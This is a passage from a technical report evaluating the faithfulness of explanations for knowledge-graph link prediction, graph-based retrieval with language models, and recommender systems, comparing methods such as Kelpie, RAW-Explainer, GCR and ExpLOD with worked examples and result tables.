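| Kelpie | Up to 4 | 85 | 91 | 59 | 98 | 96 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 58 | 68 | 44 | 70 | 87 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 54 | 80 | 34 | 75 | 81 |
| Criage | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 5 |

Data Poisoning shifts the head entity's embedding slightly in the direction that weakens the prediction, then picks the fact whose own score drops most. Criage uses an approximate formula to estimate the effect of removing a fact, and it considers only facts whose tail is one of the two entities in the prediction.

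The choice of fact matters. On FB15k, removing one fact chosen by Kelpie overturned 58 per cent of predictions, compared with 3 per cent for one chosen by Criage. It is harder to tell how much of full Kelpie's lead comes from choosing better facts and how much from removing more of them. Its explanations for ComplEx averaged between 2.3 and 3.8 facts, depending on the graph, and the comparison has no control that removes the same number of random facts about the same entity. Rossi and colleagues did show that most of the explanations contain few unnecessary facts. Leaving out a random part of each one reduced the effect on ComplEx by 39 to 62 per cent.

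Retraining also adds noise. The tests used predictions that the model got right in one training run, and a second run might get some of them wrong even with no facts removed. Removing the facts Criage chose changed only 3 per cent of ComplEx's predictions on FB15k, so noise alone can't have changed many more than that. No such check exists for TransE, because Criage's program does not support it. Kelpie's explanations overturned 92 per cent of TransE's predictions on WN18RR, but TransE put the right answer first for only 3.5 per cent of all test queries on that graph. Retraining alone may easily have changed those few correct predictions, so some of the 92 per cent could be noise.

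With ComplEx, every method except Criage did worst on FB15k-237. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to bias in the data, which makes some answers easy to predict regardless of what the graph records about the head entity. For example, if nearly everyone in a graph were American, a model might predict that Obama was American without using any fact about him. An explainer that can only cite facts about Obama would have nothing correct to report.

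Sufficient explanations for ComplEx were often very short, averaging 1.04 facts on YAGO3-10. They gave the intended answer for 86 per cent of the 1,000 entities tested on that dataset, and for 38 per cent of those tested on FB15k-237.

Some of these explanations revealed bad reasoning. Models trained on YAGO3-10 predicted people's birthplaces from their football teams. One correctly predicted that Nikola Jerkan was born in Split, and Kelpie's explanation was his affiliation with the Croatian national team. YAGO3-10 contains a lot about football and little personal information, so teams were probably the best available predictor of birthplace. The explanation is useful to a developer because it accurately shows that the model had a poor reason for its prediction.

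Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, object that Kelpie's second kind of explanation isn't sufficient in the ordinary sense, which requires that a model with only those facts would make the same prediction. Embedding models can learn almost nothing from a few triples, so Kelpie copies facts to other entities. This restricts it to facts that mention the head entity. Suppose a graph places Paris in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. All three facts together explain why Paris is a city in Europe, but Kelpie can return only the first. Ten random entities are also a small sample, less than 0.1 per cent of those in FB15k-237.

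### Repeating the removal test

Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, reran ten representative combinations of model, graph and explanation type from the Kelpie study and obtained similar results. Rerunning all the removal experiments would have taken more than four months of uninterrupted computing.

Lonardi and colleagues got a weaker result when they trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 with different settings and explained 50 correct predictions. Higher figures are better for the change in rank, and lower figures are better in the last two columns.

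| Method | Mean number of facts | Mean change in rank | Mean reciprocal rank after removal | Predictions still first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86 |
| Criage | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96 |

Kelpie overturned 28 per cent of the predictions here, compared with 59 per cent in the original study. The sample of fifty predictions is small, but chance would not normally produce so large a gap. Kondylakis had also reproduced the original result for the same model and graph, so the training settings are the most likely cause. Lonardi and colleagues changed them because the model's error on validation data had been rising during training, although its rankings still looked good. The explanations averaged 3.92 facts, close to the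 maximum of four, which suggests that Kelpie rarely found a short one that worked.

They also argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its length as well as its effect. They consider one explanation better than another only if it is shorter without being less effective, or more effective without being longer. By that standard, neither Kelpie nor Data Poisoning is better in this test, because Kelpie had about twice the effect but used nearly four times as many facts.

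Even the three measures of effect rank the methods differently. Among the methods that remove one fact, Data Poisoning comes first by mean change in rank, while Kelpie comes first by the other two measures. The differences are tiny, and 78 and 80 per cent are only one prediction apart. But the measures can also differ systematically, because mean reciprocal rank gives much more weight to changes near the top of the list. A fall from first to second lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from second to third lowers it by only 0.17. Suppose two predictions both start in second place. One explainer moves both to third, and another leaves one in second and moves the other to fourth. Each explainer has moved the answers by two places in total, but the mean reciprocal ranks are 0.33 and 0.38, so the first explainer appears better.

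The mean change in rank has the opposite fault, because one extreme case can dominate it. Criage's 0.14 came mostly from a single prediction whose rank fell a long way.

### Keeping only the explanation

A trained graph neural network still uses the graph to make predictions, so researchers can test an explanation without retraining the model. They give the model only the triples in the explanation and check whether it still finds the answer. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) uses this test to evaluate a system that explains NBFNet, a network that finds answers by combining information along paths.

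RAW-Explainer trains a small network to give every triple a weight between 0 and 1. Training favours weights that keep the right answer easy to find and are close to zero for most triples. A random walk then starts from the query entity and the model's leading answers, and tends to follow triples with high weights. Training also raises the weights in the area the walk visits most, which keeps the explanation connected. The final explanation comes from this area and contains 25 to 1,000 triples, depending on a limit the user sets. Even 25 triples is many more than a typical path explanation contains.

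With 50 triples per query on WN18RR, NBFNet's mean reciprocal rank was 0.489. The best result from the four competing explainers was 0.459. But a random walk with the same starting points and settings, and no learned weights, reached 0.483. The random walk used information about which answers the model favoured, but not about how the model had reached them.

Kubo and colleagues also tested a simpler random walk that started only from the entity in the query and used no information from the model. With RED-GNN, another path-based network, it matched or beat RAW-Explainer on WN18RR at six of the seven size limits. A method that uses no information from the model can't identify what the model relied on, but it can still score well because facts close to the entity in the query are often useful for finding the answer. High scores on this test therefore don't show that an explainer has identified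 the basis for the model's prediction.

Kubo and colleagues score explanations by the rank of the true answer, not the answer the model gave, because they want to find the patterns in the graph that support true facts. When the model's answer is wrong, however, the system searches for support for the true answer instead of explaining the model's answer.

Small graphs also differ from the complete graph a model was trained on, and this alone can make its predictions worse. On NELL-995, a graph of facts from the web, removing a random 10 per cent of the triples reduced NBFNet's mean reciprocal rank from 0.462 to 0.130. The score of a version trained on graphs with random gaps fell only from 0.472 to 0.455. Most of the first model's loss must therefore have come from its lack of training on graphs with gaps, not from the missing facts. Kubo and colleagues used a model trained with gaps to help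 train RAW-Explainer, but calculated the final scores with the original NBFNet. A low score could mean that an explanation omits important facts, or only that the model handles small graphs badly.

### Describing a classifier with concepts

The methods described so far explain models that learn from a graph. A classifier of images or sounds may never have used a graph, and its inputs are unnamed pixels or sound waves, but an ontology can supply names for them.

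Concept induction takes two sets of examples and searches an ontology for a class description that fits the first set and not the second. Sarker and colleagues proposed using it to explain neural networks in 2017, and the same group later applied it to hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output. For an image classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect images that strongly activate a neuron and others that hardly activate it.
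2. They list the objects in each image and match them to classes in the ontology.
3. A program searches for a description, such as "contains a road marking", that fits as many of the first set and as few of the second as possible.
4. The researchers collect new images that fit the description and measure how often the neuron responds.

Suppose there are 40 images in each set. The description "contains a pedestrian crossing" fits 36 images that activate the neuron and four that don't, so it sorts 72 of the 80 correctly. A program that tries thousands of descriptions may find one that fits this well by luck, so the fourth step tests the label on new images. If the neuron responds to 85 of 100 new images with crossings and 30 of 100 without, the result supports the label. If it responds to 80 of the 100 without crossings, the label is nearly useless, because the neuron responds to most images,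 with or without crossings.

A label can pass this test and still be wrong about what activates the neuron. The neuron may respond to white stripes, which crossings have, and researchers could check this with pictures of striped shirts. The test also doesn't show whether the neuron affected the network's answer. To find that out, researchers would have to switch the neuron off and see whether the answer changed.

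*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* applies a similar idea to a whole classifier. The method needs a set of inputs that people have already described in the terms of a knowledge graph. After the classifier sorts these inputs, a program searches for a query to the graph that returns the same inputs the classifier put in a given class. For example, if the classifier puts pictures of giraffes and zebras in the class "zoo", the program can use the ontology to find the shorter rule that pictures of wild animals go in "zoo". If no query matches the class exactly, the program returns an approximate one.

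Such a rule can be right for every item in the set. If the query "depicts a wild animal" returns 50 pictures and the classifier labels all 50 "zoo", the rule makes no mistakes on those pictures, though it may miss others that the classifier also labels "zoo". The rule accurately describes how the classifier labeled the set, but it doesn't establish why.

In the paper's medical example, a classifier predicts from a recording of a cough whether the patient should see a doctor. The program produces rules in the terms medical professionals used to describe the recordings, such as "dry cough", but the classifier received only the sound. If most of the dry coughs came from one clinic with a noisy microphone, the classifier might respond to the noise, and a rule about dry coughs would fit its answers equally well. The paper argues that its approach moves possible errors from the explanation method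 to the data, where people can control them more easily, but that is true here only if someone thinks to include dry coughs recorded elsewhere.

Dedalo, which explains groups of items by properties they share in a knowledge graph, has the same limitation.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Another way to score an explainer is to test it on questions whose correct explanations are already known. Halliwell and colleagues built such test data from the family relations of French royalty, which follow simple rules. For example, if Louis XIV's father was Louis XIII, and Louis XIII's father was Henry IV, then Henry IV was Louis XIV's grandfather. The first two facts are the correct explanation of the third. If an explainer names one of them and one irrelevant fact, it has found half of the correct explanation, and half of its answer is correct.

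*LinkLogic* (2024) presents an explainer for embedding models and a benchmark based on families in FB13, a graph of facts about people. Halliwell and colleagues had published a benchmark for link-prediction explanations in 2021, although *LinkLogic* describes its own as the first. Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly relied on selected examples or slow user studies. Using a benchmark takes much less computation than retraining and avoids the noise that retraining adds.

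However, it compares the explanation with the world and not with the model. Suppose a model predicts Louis XIV's grandfather correctly only because Henry IV is the most common grandfather in the data. An explainer that cites the two facts about fathers gets full marks, although the model didn't use them, while one that reports the model's shortcut gets none. Kelpie's football explanations would also get no marks, even though copying those facts to other people did change their predicted birthplaces.

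Redundant facts cause trouble here too. If the graph also records that Louis XIV was Henry IV's grandson, that fact alone justifies the answer. A benchmark that accepts only the two facts about fathers would mark that explanation wrong.

A known-answer benchmark can test faithfulness if researchers first check that the model uses the intended rule. In the royal example, they could delete each fact about fathers and see whether the prediction fails. They would need to repeat this for each model, because two models with the same accuracy may have learned different rules.

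### When the scores disagree

*From Latent to Lucid* (2024), which compares a newer explainer with Kelpie, equates faithfulness with necessary explanations. This makes deletion the deciding test. Kubo and colleagues tried several tests on the same explanations, and with 300 or more triples on WN18RR they found a different winner depending on the test:

| What the score measures | Best method |
|---|---|
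| How highly the model ranks the true answer when it has only the explanation | RAW-Explainer |
| How closely the result for each query matches the result with the full graph | PaGE-Link |
| How much the result for each query changes after the explanation is removed | PG-Explainer |

The first two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model ranks the true answer fourth with the full graph and first with only the explanation. The answer's reciprocal rank rises from 0.25 to 1, which improves the first score but worsens the second, because the result has moved 0.75 away from the original. The explanation helps the model find the true answer, but it leaves out whatever misled the model, so it doesn't properly explain why the model ranked that answer fourth.

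Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals don't depend on noisy experiments. They construct a model with four inputs that gives its answer a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give each input a weight for its importance, and the researchers score them in three ways:

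- Infidelity is the average squared difference between each weight and the actual fall in the score. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the two inputs with the highest weights remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall when those two inputs are removed. Higher is better.

| Explanation | Weights | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
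| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For B, infidelity is (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²)/4, or 25.5. Each explanation comes first on one score. A predicts the effect of removing each input perfectly, but the model's prediction falls from 20 points to 1 when only A's two most important inputs are kept. This can happen because the inputs work together, so the effect of removing one does not show how much of the prediction it can support alone.

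Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the three scores test different claims, rather than measuring the same thing more or less well. Path explanations can also make different claims. "We recommend Dunkirk because Christopher Nolan directed it" could mean that the system would not have recommended the film without the facts about Nolan, or that those facts would have been enough by themselves. If the system could also have reached Dunkirk through Hans Zimmer, the first claim may be false and the second true. Kelpie's necessary and sufficient explanations correspond roughly to these two claims. Shanklin and colleagues formally compare only scores that leave the model unchanged, so their framework does not cover Kelpie's retraining test.

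They argue that the purpose of an explanation should decide which claim to test, and they use the example of US credit decisions, where lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One proposed method uses Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Credit history and credit use get 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

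## Language models that answer from a knowledge graph

Large language models can often answer a question without a knowledge graph because the answer appeared in their training text. Developers connect them to graphs to supply missing facts and reduce invented answers, and many also present facts from the graph as explanations of the answers. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpretability as an advantage, because the graph helps people understand how a system arrives at its responses. The graph can do this only to the extent that a response comes from it and not from what the model learned in training.

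Consider the question "Where was the director of Interstellar born?" It takes two hops to answer from these triples:

- (Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan)
- (Christopher Nolan, born in, London)
- (Interstellar, music by, Hans Zimmer)
- (Hans Zimmer, born in, Frankfurt)

Most recent language models would probably answer "London" without seeing any of them.

### Retrieving facts into the prompt

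The simplest design is graph retrieval-augmented generation, or GraphRAG. A program finds the entities in the question, here Interstellar, collects nearby triples, and usually keeps those that best match the question. It adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes an answer.

This guarantees only that the facts were in the model's prompt. As *GraphRAGProv* (2026) points out, a retrieved path may show what evidence was available without showing how the model reached its answer. If the prompt contains all four triples and the model answers "London", it may have combined the first two or reproduced Nolan's birthplace from its training data, and the system would display the same triples in both cases.

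Some systems pass the retrieved triples through a graph neural network and give the resulting numbers to the language model. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ex-GraphRAG* that such a network mixes information from neighbouring entities so thoroughly that no formula can separate each entity's influence on the output. They use an additive network instead so that these influences can be separated. This helps show what information reached the language model, but not how the model used it.

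### Letting the model choose the links

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have the language model direct the search. For the question about Interstellar, it would work like this:

1. The model picks Interstellar as the starting entity.
2. A program lists the relations linked to Interstellar. The model scores them and keeps up to three, perhaps "directed by" and "music by".
3. The program finds the entities at the other end of those links, and the model again keeps up to three. Here it keeps Nolan and Zimmer.
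4. The model judges whether it has enough to answer. It doesn't, so the search continues for another hop and finds London and Frankfurt.
5. The model judges again and writes an answer, with the paths in its prompt.

The search stops after three hops and needs at most 22 calls to the model. If the paths never seem sufficient, the model answers from memory. Even when they do seem sufficient, the answer does not have to match them.

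Sun and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength. In one of their examples, the system needed Australia's majority party, but the graph had no link from the country to that party. The model found that Anthony Albanese was prime minister and supplied his party from memory. The path shown to a user would therefore omit his party, which the answer depended on.

They also examined the correct answers on three datasets. Roughly 20 per cent relied on memory alone, and about 7 per cent combined memory with a path. These figures don't show how many of the remaining answers would have changed without the paths, because they come from classifying finished answers.

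In another comparison, Sun and colleagues checked the relations in the paths against those in reference queries. For correct answers, the two sets were identical in 30 per cent of cases on average and had nothing in common in 21 per cent. The researchers take the second figure as evidence that the system found new routes to the answer. Some may be real alternatives, but a model that had memorised the answer could also have displayed an unrelated path.

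*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates planning from retrieval. The model first writes a plan that contains only relations, such as "directed by, then born in". A program then starts at Interstellar and retrieves every path that fits the plan, which here is only the path to London. The model reads the retrieved paths and writes its answer. Every retrieved path is guaranteed to exist in the graph and match the plan, but the model can still answer without using it.

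Luo, Li and colleagues taught the model to plan using questions with known answers, treating the shortest paths from question to answer as good plans. Such a path may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Jonathan Nolan, who co-wrote Interstellar, was born in London, as was its director, so "written by, then born in" would count as a good plan for a question about the director's birthplace. Other examples should teach the model that "directed by" works more often, but the method doesn't check what a path means.

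### Permitting only paths in the graph

Constrained decoding limits what the model can write. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, present a system called GCR, which first lists every path of up to two hops from the question's entities. It stores them in a prefix tree, which records the tokens that can follow each partial path. As the model writes a path, the tree rules out all other tokens:

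P(path) = Π P(wᵢ | question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th token, and C is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model has written "Interstellar" and gives "directed by" a probability of 0.5, "filmed in" 0.3 and "music by" 0.2, treating each phrase as one token. The example graph has no "filmed in" link, so the probability of that phrase drops to zero. If the model goes on to write "Christopher Nolan, born in", the only possible ending is "London", even if the model gave another city a higher probability.

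The graph therefore determines where the path ends. If someone changed Nolan's birthplace in the graph to Paris, the path would end there. But once the path is complete, the model can write any candidate answer. GCR produces ten paths with candidate answers, and a second, general-purpose model reads them and writes the final answer, also without restriction.

With ChatGPT as this second model, 80.0 per cent of GCR's answers were correct on WebQSP, a set of questions based on the Freebase graph, compared with 58.0 per cent without it. On CWQ, a harder set based on the same graph, the figures were 61.1 and 32.8 per cent. Much of the choice between answers therefore happens after the constrained step.

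*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) has the model write a chain of triples one at a time, rather than listing whole paths in advance. The model first chooses from the triples that contain the question's entity, and the permitted triples are updated after each step. This also ensures that the chain exists in the graph.

A path may exist in the graph and still not answer the question. Both methods would permit the path from Interstellar through Hans Zimmer to Frankfurt. In one of GCR's own examples, which asks who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the path runs from Ferguson to one of his children and then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct and both links are in the graph, but two people can have a child without being married.

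Luo, Zhao and colleagues call reasoning faithful if its path is in the graph, which is a much weaker requirement than this report's definition of faithfulness. GCR scores 100 per cent by their standard. When the researchers removed the constraint, the path was in the graph for 48.1 per cent of the correctly answered CWQ questions, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. In one unconstrained example, the path gave JaMarcus Russell's birthplace as Tampa, but the model correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", which can't have come from the path.

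The CWQ result suggests that many correct answers didn't depend on a valid path. On WebQSP, however, accuracy fell substantially without the constraint, so the constraint probably helped the model find answers.

### What each design makes certain

A fourth design avoids some of these gaps by taking the answer directly from the graph. A language model translates the question into a formal query, roughly "find the birthplace of whoever directed Interstellar", and a database runs it. The query and the triples that match it explain the answer because they are what produced it. *GraphRAGProv* takes this approach and also links each triple to the passage of text it came from.

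The translation can still fail. Luo, Li and colleagues note that language models often write queries that a database can't run. A query may also run correctly but retrieve the answer to a different question. KAG is a system that searches text when its search of the graph finds nothing. According to figures cited in *GraphRAGProv*, it answered from the graph in 33 per cent of cases on HotpotQA, 34 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18 per cent on MuSiQue, three datasets in which each question requires several facts.

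| Design | What is certain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG with facts in the prompt | The model received the displayed facts | Whether it used them |
| Think-on-Graph | The model chose the links it followed | Whether the answer came from the path, memory or both |
| Reasoning on Graphs | The paths exist and fit the model's plan | Whether the plan suits the question and the answer came from the paths |
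| GCR and Decoding on Graphs | The model wrote a path that exists | Whether the path answers the question and determined the answer |
| A query run on the graph | The query and matching triples produced the answer | Whether the query means the same as the question |

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score based on similar distinctions. The score separates answers that the graph produced, answers that the model completed after the graph supplied partial results, and answers that came from the model's memory alone. GCR's answers would appear to belong in the second group, even though every path it displays is valid.

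### How many answers models already know

If a model gives the same answer without a graph, the path it displays may have made no difference to the answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by testing the model alone, but the result depends heavily on how they prompt it and choose its answer. In tests by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT alone scored 59.3 per cent on WebQSP with a simple prompt, and 83.5 per cent when they sampled several answers and took the most common one. GCR with ChatGPT scored 92.6 per cent, which is 33 points above the first result and nine above the second. On CWQ, ChatGPT alone scored 34.7 per cent with the simple prompt and 56.0 per cent with sampling, compared with 72.7 per cent for GCR.

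On some other datasets, the graph added little because the language model already answered most questions correctly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini alone scored 91 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 89 per cent on FreebaseQA, and that GCR raised both scores to 94. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, GCR raised the score from 75 to 79. ChatGPT and GPT-4o-mini date from 2022 and 2024, and the strongest current models would probably answer more of these questions correctly without a graph.

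*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) used harder questions and reported a very different result. Mistral-Small-4, a recent model, correctly answered only five of 30 questions selected from 2WikiMultiHopQA from memory. The share of questions that models can answer from memory therefore varies between tests, and researchers testing whether a model uses a graph should first remove the questions it can answer without one.

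Errors in the datasets make the scores harder to interpret. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 questions from WebQSP and 300 from CWQ. The checkers judged only 52 per cent of the listed answers correct in WebQSP and 49.33 per cent in CWQ. Since both datasets draw on Freebase, a system that reads Freebase may reproduce a wrong or outdated answer and get credit for it, while a model that gives the right answer from its training data is marked wrong. This could exaggerate the benefit of the graph.

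### Removing the facts that a model cites

Terrenzi and colleagues excluded the five questions that the model could already answer and used the other 25 to test citations. Their main system was an agent, a language model that selects which parts of a graph to search. The graph had 1,815 entities, many with linked passages of text. On average, the agent visited 11.9 entities per question and cited 1.9.

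For each question, the researchers noted which entities the agent had cited, altered the graph and ran the agent again. They did the same with a second agent, which had to submit its evidence before its answer, and with ordinary GraphRAG, which received its facts in a single prompt. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 25. The fraction in the third row is an average.

| What the researchers changed | Agent | Agent that cites first | Ordinary GraphRAG |
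|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Removed the cited entities | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Removed a random set of the same size | 21 | 19 | 14.7 |
| Removed everything except the cited entities | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Hid only the text of uncited entities | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Removed entities visited but not cited | 17 | 17 | 14 |

For the main agent, removing the cited entities turned 13 right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. Removing random entities did no comparable damage, so the citations identified information that mattered. This is much better evidence than the existence of a path in the graph, and it comes from questions that the model couldn't answer from memory.

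However, the paper describes the randomly removed items as entities in one place and as passages of text in another. If they were passages, removing them may have disturbed the graph less than removing the cited entities did, which would weaken the comparison. With only 25 questions, small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

The citations were also incomplete. Six of the main agent's 19 correct answers stayed correct after the cited entities were removed, so other parts of the graph must often have contained enough information to answer. Requiring an agent to choose its evidence before answering didn't make that evidence sufficient. When only the cited entities remained, the agent that had to cite first got seven answers right, about as few as when those entities were removed.

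This may be partly because an agent needs uncited entities to get from one cited entity to another. If it cites Interstellar and London but not Nolan, removing Nolan breaks the path between them. When Terrenzi and colleagues kept all the entities and links and hid only the uncited text, the agent that cited first recovered to 15 correct answers. They conclude that an explanation of an answer should include the whole search as well as the final citations.

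In systems that also retrieve passages of text, the passages may contribute more to accuracy than the graph does. *PAGE-RAG* (2026), which answers questions about long documents, reports accuracy of 90.1 per cent for the full system. Removing the explicit paths and related hints lowered it to 87.9 per cent, whereas removing text retrieval lowered it to 58.2 per cent. Removing the paths had a somewhat larger effect on questions that the system had selected as needing them, lowering accuracy from 94.1 to 89.7 per cent.

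*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) suggests one reason why paths may add little. Graph facts in its prompts tended to repeat the retrieved text and produced no reliable gain in accuracy. In one case, the system displayed the fact that a scale called DPCC-MS measures doctor-patient communication. The fact was relevant, but a passage in the same prompt also stated it, so the display couldn't show whether the model had used the graph fact or the passage.

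Changing a fact is a more informative test than removing it. Suppose researchers replace (Christopher Nolan, born in, London) with (Christopher Nolan, born in, Paris) and ask where Nolan was born. If the system answers "Paris", the triple determined the answer. If it still answers "London", the answer came from the model's memory, and any path it displays to Paris contradicts that answer.

Sun and colleagues asked Think-on-Graph where the team with the mascot Phillie Phanatic holds its spring training. It answered "Bright House Field", the stadium's old name, and the graph path it displayed included a triple with that same name. The outdated triple probably caused the mistake, though the model could also have learned the old name in training.

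### Accuracy scores that overlook missing evidence

Common measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Ahmad and Khan found that these scores correlate only weakly with how well the graph supports an answer. Removing graph retrieval preserved the overlap scores but eliminated the traceable evidence. Nasir and colleagues give no figures or model names, so their account doesn't show how large or general the effect was.

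Some of this result follows from the set-up, since a system that doesn't search a graph has no path to display. The unchanged scores are more informative. The model may have already known the answers and not needed the paths. The scores may also have missed a real decline. For example, if the reference answer is "Christopher Nolan was born in London", the false answer "Christopher Nolan was born in Paris" contains five of its six words, while the correct answer "London" contains only one.

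*RAGXplain* (2025), which presents a tool for finding faults in retrieval systems, reports a mismatch in the other direction. On two datasets, text-overlap scores fell while measures of how well the sources supported the answers improved. The paper attributes the drop to very short reference answers, since the system's answers were correct but longer. Language models judged the support, so those measures may also contain errors. Even so, text overlap is a poor way to test whether an answer rests on a graph.

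### Checking an answer and explaining a model

Developers can reply that a source is useful even if the model didn't base its answer on it. *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) values traceability, the ability to track and verify where information came from, because it helps researchers judge whether an answer is reliable. A scientist who gets the exact paper and paragraph can read it and judge the answer, whether the model relied on the paragraph or found it afterwards.

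Graphs can make answers easier to check and more accurate. A user who cares only about Nolan's birthplace can confirm the two triples and accept "London". Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that graph-based tools could halve the number of hallucinated answers on MoNaCo, a set of complex questions based on Wikipedia.

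The check works only if the facts are true and are enough to establish the answer. Luo, Li and colleagues give an example in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is Charlie's father. Their system would answer that Charlie is Alice's child. A user could confirm both facts and still accept a wrong answer, because Alice might be Charlie's stepmother.

Displayed evidence can also be incomplete when a query produces the answer. Nasir and colleagues built a system that uses fixed queries and rules to analyse companies, and they audited 21 of its findings. For two of them, the system had reported an unusual market reaction based on trading volume but left the volume out of the evidence it supplied. After a repair, the evidence was sufficient for all 21. The audit checks whether the stored facts support the finding, so it can miss a wrong number that leads to the same conclusion.

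A successful check verifies one answer, but explaining the model that gave it requires measuring what influenced its output. KG-SMILE (Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, 2025) is a method for doing this that identifies the entities and relations with the most influence on each GraphRAG answer.

Sun and colleagues propose that users who spot an error trace it to a triple and fix it there, as they could with the stadium's old name. The fix will correct the answer only if the model takes the answer from the graph. If the model answers from memory, it may keep giving the old name alongside a path that contains the new one.

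## Studies with users and experts

Studies with people measure whether participants like or trust a system, understand it, make better decisions with it, and notice when it is wrong. Most of the evidence is about liking and trust, and very little is about noticing errors.

### Feeling that one understands a recommendation

ExpLOD, which explains recommendations made by another program, looks for properties that the recommended items share with items the user liked. It gives each property p a score:

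score(p) = (α × share of liked items with p + β × share of recommended items with p) × IDF(p)

IDF, or inverse document frequency, is high for rare properties. The developers set α and β to 0.5. Suppose a user liked four films, two of them by Christopher Nolan, and the program recommends only Dunkirk. The part in brackets is 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. If Nolan directed 10 of the 8,000 films in the data, and IDF is the natural logarithm of 8,000/10, the score is 0.75 × 6.7, or 5.0. If the property "American film" applies to Dunkirk, three of the liked films and half of all films, its score is only 0.6, so ExpLOD writes a sentence about Nolan instead.

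*ExpLOD* (Musto, Narducci and colleagues, 2016) tested these explanations with 308 people. ExpLOD's explanations did better than those that cited an item's popularity and those that ignored the user's tastes. *Linked Open Data-based Explanations for Transparent Recommender Systems* (Musto, Narducci and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger study, with 680 people and recommendations of films, books and musical artists. Each person received recommendations from one of three programs. The first was a collaborative filter, which relied on the ratings of 100 similar users. The second compared descriptions of the items, such as plot summaries, and the third used Personalized PageRank, which ranks items by spreading scores through a network, starting from items the user liked.

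The researchers also tested a version of ExpLOD that uses broader connections. For example, if two films have different directors, the explanation can include an award that both directors won. People rated the statement "I understood why this movie was recommended to me", or its equivalent for books and music, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Recommender | Films, shared properties | Films, broader | Books, shared properties | Books, broader | Music, shared properties | Music, broader |
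|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized PageRank | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.80 | 3.79 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| Comparison of descriptions | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.55 |
| Collaborative filter | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

For films, the ratings did not differ significantly between the three programs. The collaborative filter had no information about directors or genres, so the explanations could not have given its reasons. People who read explanations of its recommendations were still about as likely to say they understood the recommendation as people who got theirs from the other two programs.

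With books, the collaborative filter's recommendations had less in common with what people already liked, and ExpLOD found an average of only 1.83 properties to mention, out of a maximum of three. Broader connections raised this to 2.32 and the average rating from 3.13 to 3.39, and the significant gap between the collaborative filter and Personalized PageRank disappeared. Musto and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted explanations that would work with any recommender. They state that ExpLOD explains why someone might like an item, not how the recommender works. But the question on the questionnaire was why the system had recommended the item, and the broader connections made people more confident that they knew, although the recommender had used none of those connections.

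### Persuading people and helping them choose

Bellini, Schiavone and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems*, built a recommender whose explanations have a closer connection to its choices. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In this one, each unit of the middle layer stands for an entity or category in DBpedia, such as a director or "cyberpunk films". The middle layer is:

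h = g(X × (W₁ ∘ M))

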